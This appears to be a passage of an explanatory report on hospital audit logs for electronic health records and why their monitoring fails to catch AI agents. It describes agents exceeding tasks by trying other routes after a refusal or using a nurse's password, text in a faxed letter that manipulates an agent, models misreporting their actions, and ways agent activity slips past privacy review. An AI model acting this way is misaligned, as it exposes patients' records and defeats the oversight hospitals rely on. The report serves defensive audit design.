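No privacy office can read a whole log, so hospitals use software to pick out suspicious entries. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes a common design, in which the software links human resources data with EHR activity reports and raises an alert when, for example, an employee opens the record of a coworker, relative, neighbor or VIP. The privacy office then checks each alert to see whether the employee had a work reason to open the record.

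*To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019) gives alert counts for rules of this kind at Vanderbilt University Medical Center over 56 working days in 2017. On an average day, employees opened patients' records about 192,000 times, counting each pair of employee and patient once. About 197 of these accesses raised an alert only because the employee and patient shared a surname, and 140 only because they lived within half a mile of each other. Including alerts for coworkers, shared addresses and combinations of these signals, the rules raised about 461 alerts a day, or 0.24 percent of accesses.

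The vast majority of those alerts were false positives, because many unrelated people share a surname, and hospital employees often live near the hospital and go there when they are ill. The study's simulations assumed that auditors could investigate 30 to 70 alerts a day, which would leave most of the 461 unexamined.

Hospitals can clear some alerts automatically when a simple reason explains the access. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018) analyzed 8 million accesses from one week in a large record system. Five simple reasons explained between 16 and 43 percent of the high-risk accesses. A person would have to check the rest, though they were not necessarily improper.

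### Explaining ordinary access

Another approach starts from the legitimate reasons for opening a chart. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) tested it on one week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System. The logs recorded about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. Each entry gave only the time, the user, the patient and an action code.

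The software looks for a path through the hospital's database from the patient to the user. If Alice has an appointment with Dr. Dave, the appointment explains why Dr. Dave opened her chart. If a doctor visited her or wrote a document about her, that explains the doctor's access too. An access also counts as explained if the same user has opened the same chart before.

These basic reasons explained 90 percent of accesses, mostly because so many accesses were repeats. When Fabbri and LeFevre looked only at first accesses, appointments, visits and documents explained about 11 percent. The database usually linked an appointment to the doctor but not to the nurse working with them. Fabbri and LeFevre then used six days of logs to find groups of users who opened the same patients' charts. One group clearly consisted of cancer center staff. With these groups added, the software explained over 94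 percent of all accesses on the seventh day.

Even a 6 percent remainder would be up to about 38,000 accesses if the seventh day was typical. *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (Fabbri and Lefevre, 2013) later added patients' diagnoses as another source of reasons for access, so that compliance officers would have fewer accesses to check by hand.

The method can also explain improper access. If a clerk reads her neighbor's chart on Monday and again on Tuesday, the first access explains the second, although the first may still stand out. To measure wrong explanations, Fabbri and LeFevre added fake accesses that paired users with patients at random. Over 90 percent of the first accesses their groups explained were real. But people don't snoop at random. If a nurse looked up a colleague treated in her own department, the method would probably explain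 the access even though it was improper.

### Ranking suspicious access

Software can also learn from past investigations. Boxwala and colleagues (2011) trained statistical models on accesses that hospital security officers had judged, to rank new accesses by how suspicious they looked. *Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) extended this approach with a technique that online shops use to recommend products. Its model scores each pairing of employee and patient using known facts, such as a shared surname, and patterns in earlier accesses. It performed better than models that used only the known facts.

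The raw data covered 34.1 million accesses over six months at two Boston hospitals. Security officers labeled 1,504 of them, or about one in 23,000. Menon and colleagues explain that officers analyze each case at length and can generally handle no more than a few hundred per review period. The officers also tended to label conspicuous cases, so a model trained on their labels may be worst at finding less obvious ones.

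In the Boston data, each employee's accesses were either all violations or all proper, because the officers had picked suspicious employees and then sampled what those employees did. A model could have scored perfectly just by learning which employees were violators, so the researchers had to remove the identities. Flagging an agent's whole account would be useless, because a reviewer may need to find three improper accesses among thousands of proper ones made by the same account on the same day.

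Newer studies report high scores, but often on synthetic data. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* (Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to reproduce normal entries in synthetic logs and flag entries it reproduced badly. It scored 0.93 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Iqbal and colleagues note that tests on real audit logs are rare.

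*Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange* (Hoang, 2026) simulated 500 sessions in which staff at several organizations opened shared records. Simple rules caught all 99 planted anomalies, and about 85 percent of the alerts were correct. But a fifth of the sessions were anomalous, a higher share than any real hospital would expect. The rules wrongly flagged about 4 percent of normal sessions, and the same rate on Vanderbilt's 192,000 daily accesses would produce roughly 8,000 false alerts a day.

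Even on real data, accuracy is a poor measure of detection when improper accesses are rare. *Securing electronic health records against insider threats* reports about 99 percent accuracy on labeled data from a UK hospital. In a log where ten accesses in a million are improper, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.999 percent accurate.

### Why these signals fit people better than agents

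Rules that compare HR data with patient data don't work when an agent runs on a service account, because the agent has no surname, home address or coworkers to compare. The person who asked the agent a question does, but the required log entry doesn't identify her.

The time of access and the number of charts opened are little better as warning signs. An agent that prepares the next day's clinic is designed to work at 3 a.m. and read hundreds of charts in a row, so an alert based on either signal will go off every night unless someone switches it off for that account. These signals are already unreliable for human staff. Fabbri, who founded a company that sells log-review software, told Healthcare IT News in *Cybersecurity 'context' matters when protecting patient data, expert says* that reviewers should look at the context of an access and not just at counts. For example, a doctor may see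 a patient and write the note 24 hours later.

An agent's path through the chart also looks different from a person's. *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* includes sample log entries from Epic, a widely used EHR. Over eight minutes, one health care worker saves a flowsheet, opens a tab of past encounters, looks at other orders and the patient's history, copies the flowsheet forward and turns to the medications. A reviewer can follow what that person was doing. An agent doesn't click on tabs, and its queries may all arrive within a second, so a model of normal clicking would flag all its tasks as unusual.

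Using care relationships to explain access has the opposite problem. A service account has no appointments, but after a few months it will have read most regular patients' charts at least once. The rule that treats repeat access as explained would then cover nearly everything the account did.

### When improper access is rare

Agents could overwhelm log review even if they never did anything wrong, as an invented example shows. Suppose hospital staff open records 1,000,000 times a day and 10 of those accesses are improper. A detector catches 90 percent of the improper accesses and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. Agents then raise the daily total to 10,000,000 accesses without adding any improper ones. The last row assumes each alert takes ten minutes to check and reviewers work eight hours a day.

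| | People only | People and agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Accesses a day** | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| **Improper accesses** | 10 | 10 |
| **True alerts** | 9 | 9 |
| **False alerts** | About 1,000 | About 10,000 |
| **Share of alerts that are true** | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| **Reviewers needed** | About 21 | About 210 |

The example makes fairly generous assumptions about its hypothetical detector. Vanderbilt's rules flagged 0.24 percent of accesses, more than twice the example's rate of false alerts, and nobody knows what share of improper accesses those rules caught.

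If agents also made mistakes that raised the number of improper accesses to 100 among the 10 million, the share of true alerts would return to 0.9 percent. But the hospital would still need about 210 reviewers, and if it could afford only 21, it would miss most of the 90 cases the detector had flagged.

The example assumes that the detector treats agents and people alike. If the log shows which accesses came from agents, the hospital can run the old detector on only the million accesses by people and get the same 1,000 false alerts as before. It can check the agents' nine million accesses with a test designed for them. The tenfold increase is therefore partly a result of not labeling agents' accesses in the log, a problem that is worst where agents share clinicians' logins.

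### Eight failures and the four questions

The table lists the expected outcomes at a hospital whose EHR records only what federal certification requires, whose agent runs on its own service account, and whose privacy office uses HR-based alerts. Excess reading has two rows because the log handles its two forms differently. The outcomes are inferences from the rules and the earlier cases. The silent access experiment did not test hospital logs.

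| Failure | Recorded? | Traced? | Flagged? | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stolen vendor credentials** | Yes | Vendor's account, not the intruder | Perhaps, if volume jumps | Unlikely |
| **Excess reading, right patient** | Category of data only | Agent only | No | No |
| **Excess reading, wrong patient** | Yes | Agent only | Unlikely | No |
| **Snooping through an agent** | Yes | Agent only | No | No |
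| **Leftover access** | Yes, inside the EHR | Agent, but no current owner | Unlikely | No |
| **Data sent to an unapproved tool** | Export only | Person, not the tool | Unlikely | No |
| **Agent exceeding its task** | Only inside the EHR | Whichever account it used | Perhaps | Unlikely |
| **Manipulation by text** | The query, not its cause | Agent only | Unlikely | No |
| **Wrongful change to the record** | Yes, before and after | Agent only | Not by privacy review | Sometimes, through clinical checks |

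Inside the EHR, most of the failures leave a log entry, but it usually looks like the agent's normal work.

When an intruder uses **stolen vendor credentials**, the logs record each query under the name of the vendor's agent, which the hospital expects to see. *From Simulation to Healthcare* describes monitoring software that learns how much data each user normally requests and raises an alert when the volume jumps or the requests go beyond the user's usual records. This would probably catch an intruder who tried to copy everything at once, but one who worked slowly could stay within the agent's usual volume. The intruder at TriZetto read insurance records for most of a year before the company noticed.

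**Excess reading.** When an agent reads more of the right patient's chart than it needs, the log entry stays the same, as in the potassium example. Opening the wrong patient's chart creates a separate entry, but the log doesn't connect it to the task. A reviewer who saw five patients named Smith among the night's thousands of entries would have no reason to think that the agent needed only one.

**Snooping through an agent.** The clerk who asks an agent about her neighbor avoids the surname and address rules because the log contains neither her name nor a link to her HR file. The hospital might have caught her if she had opened the chart herself. This is the clearest case of an agent making existing log review less effective.

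**Leftover access.** An abandoned overnight job produces the same log entries as it did when people still read its summaries, so reviewing accesses won't reveal that it has been abandoned. The hospital would do better to match its active accounts to the people responsible for them and check whether anyone still opens the output. A forgotten calendar invitation, like the one in Ontario, would not appear in the EHR's log.

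**Data sent to an unapproved tool.** The EHR's log shows an export at most, and researchers and billing staff export files every day, so the entry may not stand out. Even if network monitoring catches the upload within minutes, the other company already has the file, and an alert can only help get it deleted.

When **an agent exceeds its task**, refused requests could be a useful warning. *eHealth Cloud Security Challenges* describes an audit-trail profile from Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise, a body that sets out how hospital systems should use common standards. The profile requires enough information to show which login attempts failed and which users opened which records, so an agent that tried several routes after a refusal might attract attention. But if it found and used a nurse's password, the log would show the nurse as the user, and the hospital would start by investigating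 her. In the Australian case, the agency that ran the Medicare site learned of the intrusion from OpenAI.

**Manipulation by text.** The log can show that the agent opened a second patient's chart, but not that a sentence in a faxed letter caused this. If the sentence only makes the agent state a false diagnosis, the agent needs no extra access, so the log would contain nothing unusual. Kearns found that this kind of attack was also the hardest to stop by narrowing permissions.

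**Wrongful changes.** The required log is strongest here because it covers changes in more detail than reads. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* notes that the edit history in audit logs can serve as evidence in malpractice cases. This history helps establish what happened after a patient has been harmed. But privacy reviewers look for improper viewing, so an order in the right patient's chart gives them no reason to investigate. A pharmacist or a software dose limit may stop a tenfold overdose before anyone gives it, but a wrong dose that looks plausible is much more likely to get through.

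### The clinician's login or a service account

Some of these verdicts change if the agent acts under the login of the clinician or clerk who uses it.

Snooping becomes much easier to detect because the log identifies the clerk and the address rule raises an alert. The hospital can then warn the clerk quickly. In the email trial, the medical center sent warnings on the night it detected the access, according to The HIPAA Journal.

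When the log records an agent's actions under a doctor's name, the hospital can no longer tell what she did from what the agent did. Suppose she opens 40 charts a day and her agent opens another 400. Software that learns her normal volume will treat about 440 as normal, so 20 charts that she reads out of curiosity won't stand out from the usual daily variation. The log also attributes the agent's errors to her, such as opening the wrong chart. If she opens a wrong chart on purpose, she can blame the agent, and the hospital may be unable to prove otherwise.

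When an agent uses its own service account, the logs separate its work from everyone else's. Reviewers can then apply rules written for that agent, and doctors aren't blamed for its strange queries. But the logs don't show who asked the agent to run a query.

If the log has room for only one name, the clinician's login is the safer choice for work she requests while logged in. Using it keeps the existing checks on snooping in place and limits the agent to what she is allowed to see. Overnight work has no logged-in clinician, so the agent needs its own service account. Neither choice makes the work fully traceable, because an investigator needs to know both who requested it and what carried it out.

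### The case that agents are easier to audit

An engineer could reasonably object that these verdicts judge agents by logs designed for people. A nurse's reason for opening a chart exists only in her memory, and she may forget it or lie about it. The software around an agent can save the question it was asked, each tool call, the data returned and the answer. Nobody could record a nurse's work in that detail, and most people would find the attempt intolerable.

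Agents that do one job are also more predictable than staff. An agent that prepares tomorrow's clinic should open only the charts of patients on tomorrow's schedule. If it opens the charts of all 200 scheduled patients and three others, the hospital has three entries to check. This is a far better test than checking whether the user and patient share a surname, and its false alerts would come mostly from late changes to the schedule.

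Ghafouri's experiment partly supports this argument, since the reviewing models did much better once they were given each tool call. A hospital with complete records could use such models to review every task, though false warnings would remain a problem.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, go further and propose recording every point where information moves through an agent's software. When a document enters the model's working text, the software records its source and how far to trust it. When the agent acts, the software records the time, the component that acted, the person or organization responsible, and the approval that allowed it. Each record also contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that later deletions or changes can be detected. In 240 test runs with planted faults, these records made it possible to locate root causes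 and catch violations that logs of tool calls alone had missed.

The researchers ran that test on their own software with faults they had planted, so it is better evidence that such records are possible than that they would work in a hospital. It does suggest that the records could help reveal text manipulation, since an investigator could see that the faxed letter was added to the agent's input just before the strange query.

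Ordinary agent records fall well short of this. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing records of agents' work and found they rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. In a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, the best of three early methods identified the step responsible for the failure in only 14.2 percent of cases. Newer models may do better, but they cannot recover approvals missing from the records.

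The claim that agents are predictable holds for narrow tasks and weakens as tasks become more open. If a doctor asks which of her diabetic patients have missed a blood test, the agent could search in several ways, and two competent people might open different charts to answer her. Agents can also lose track of their limits. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which programs that condense an agent's history to save space kept, on average, only 17 percent of the user's constraints. An instruction to open only one patient's chart could be lost halfway through a long task. If the agent then opened other charts, the access log would show those charts but not the lost instruction.

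A model's own explanation of its actions is also weak evidence, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Shah and Kathrotia therefore have the surrounding software write the records and keep them where the agent cannot change them. Their design does not protect against an operator who can rewrite the records, and for many hospitals the operator is the vendor whose agent is under investigation. A hospital could reduce that risk by requiring the vendor to send it the latest fingerprint each day. The hospital could then detect changes to old records without having to store the transcripts.

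The objection is right about what agents make possible, but the hospital in the table gets none of these benefits because no current rule requires the records.

### Additions that would change the verdicts

Adding a few short fields to the required logs would make these failures much easier to detect. The table lists the fields, along with existing standards that at least partly support them.

| Addition | What a reviewer could then do | Existing support |
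|---|---|---|
| **A separate identity for each agent** | Apply different tests to agents and people, and see which agent acted | SMART on FHIR gives each registered program its own identifier |
| **The person behind each request** | Use HR-based alerts on snooping through an agent | AuditEvent can mark who made the request; an OAuth extension for exchanging tokens can name both the person and the software acting for them |
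| **The task and its purpose** | Spot charts and data that the task did not call for | AuditEvent has a place for the purpose |
| **A task number shared with the vendor** | Find the transcript behind a strange entry | Trace Context, a general web standard, passes such numbers between systems |
| **An owner and an end date for each account** | Find access that nobody needs | A hospital's own register of accounts is enough |

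Separate identities help only if vendors give each agent its own. A vendor can register one program and run five agents through it, putting all five under the same name. The hospital's contract would have to forbid that, at least until a federal rule does.

Recording who made each request to the agent would do more than any other addition to help the logs reveal snooping. It would also let hospitals keep using care relationships to explain access. The software could link the agent's opening of Alice's chart to a request from Dr. Dave, and link Dr. Dave to Alice through her appointment with him. If a clerk with no connection to Alice made the request, the software would find no explanation and send the entry to a reviewer.

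Lee and colleagues also recommend that access logs record an agent's tool calls with the task and purpose. The software that starts the task should fill in the last two fields, since a model could supply a plausible reason for opening any chart. A useful entry would point to something the hospital can check, such as an appointment number or a list of patients.

If each log entry recorded the agent's task, reviewers could flag any chart the agent opened that was not on its list. This would make it easier to detect wrong charts, stolen credentials used outside a genuine task, and planted text that sends an agent to another patient. To detect excess reading within the right chart, the log would also need the exact query or a list of the results it returned.

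Shared fields matter even more when data cross between organizations. In Hoang's simulation, the strongest sign of trouble was access outside normal hours by someone from a provider other than the patient's own. A reviewer can use that combination only if every organization records both facts in a compatible way. Hoang recommends agreeing on the fields before adding more elaborate detection, and it makes sense for hospitals and agent vendors to do the same.

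More detailed logs would still miss some failures. No field in the EHR's log will show what a worker pasted into a chatbot, so giving staff an approved tool that they prefer may help more than adding fields. A wrong dose within the normal range will also look right in the log, even if the entry describes the task fully.

Better entries would not make review fast enough either. Menon and colleagues describe the usual process as purely retrospective, occurring after the damage may have been done. Vanderbilt tried to act earlier by showing a warning before some records opened, and about 19 percent of users who saw it turned back. But the warning relies on the user's fear of being caught, and some who turned back probably had a good reason to look.

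A hard limit on how many charts an account can retrieve is more promising for agents. At ten charts a second, the invented rate used earlier, a thief who started at midnight could copy 288,000 charts before a reviewer arrived at eight. If the agent needs 200 charts for the next day's clinic, the hospital could set its interface to stop the account at 250, which the thief would reach in 25 seconds. Somebody would have to be on call to raise the limit when a clinic added patients late in the evening.
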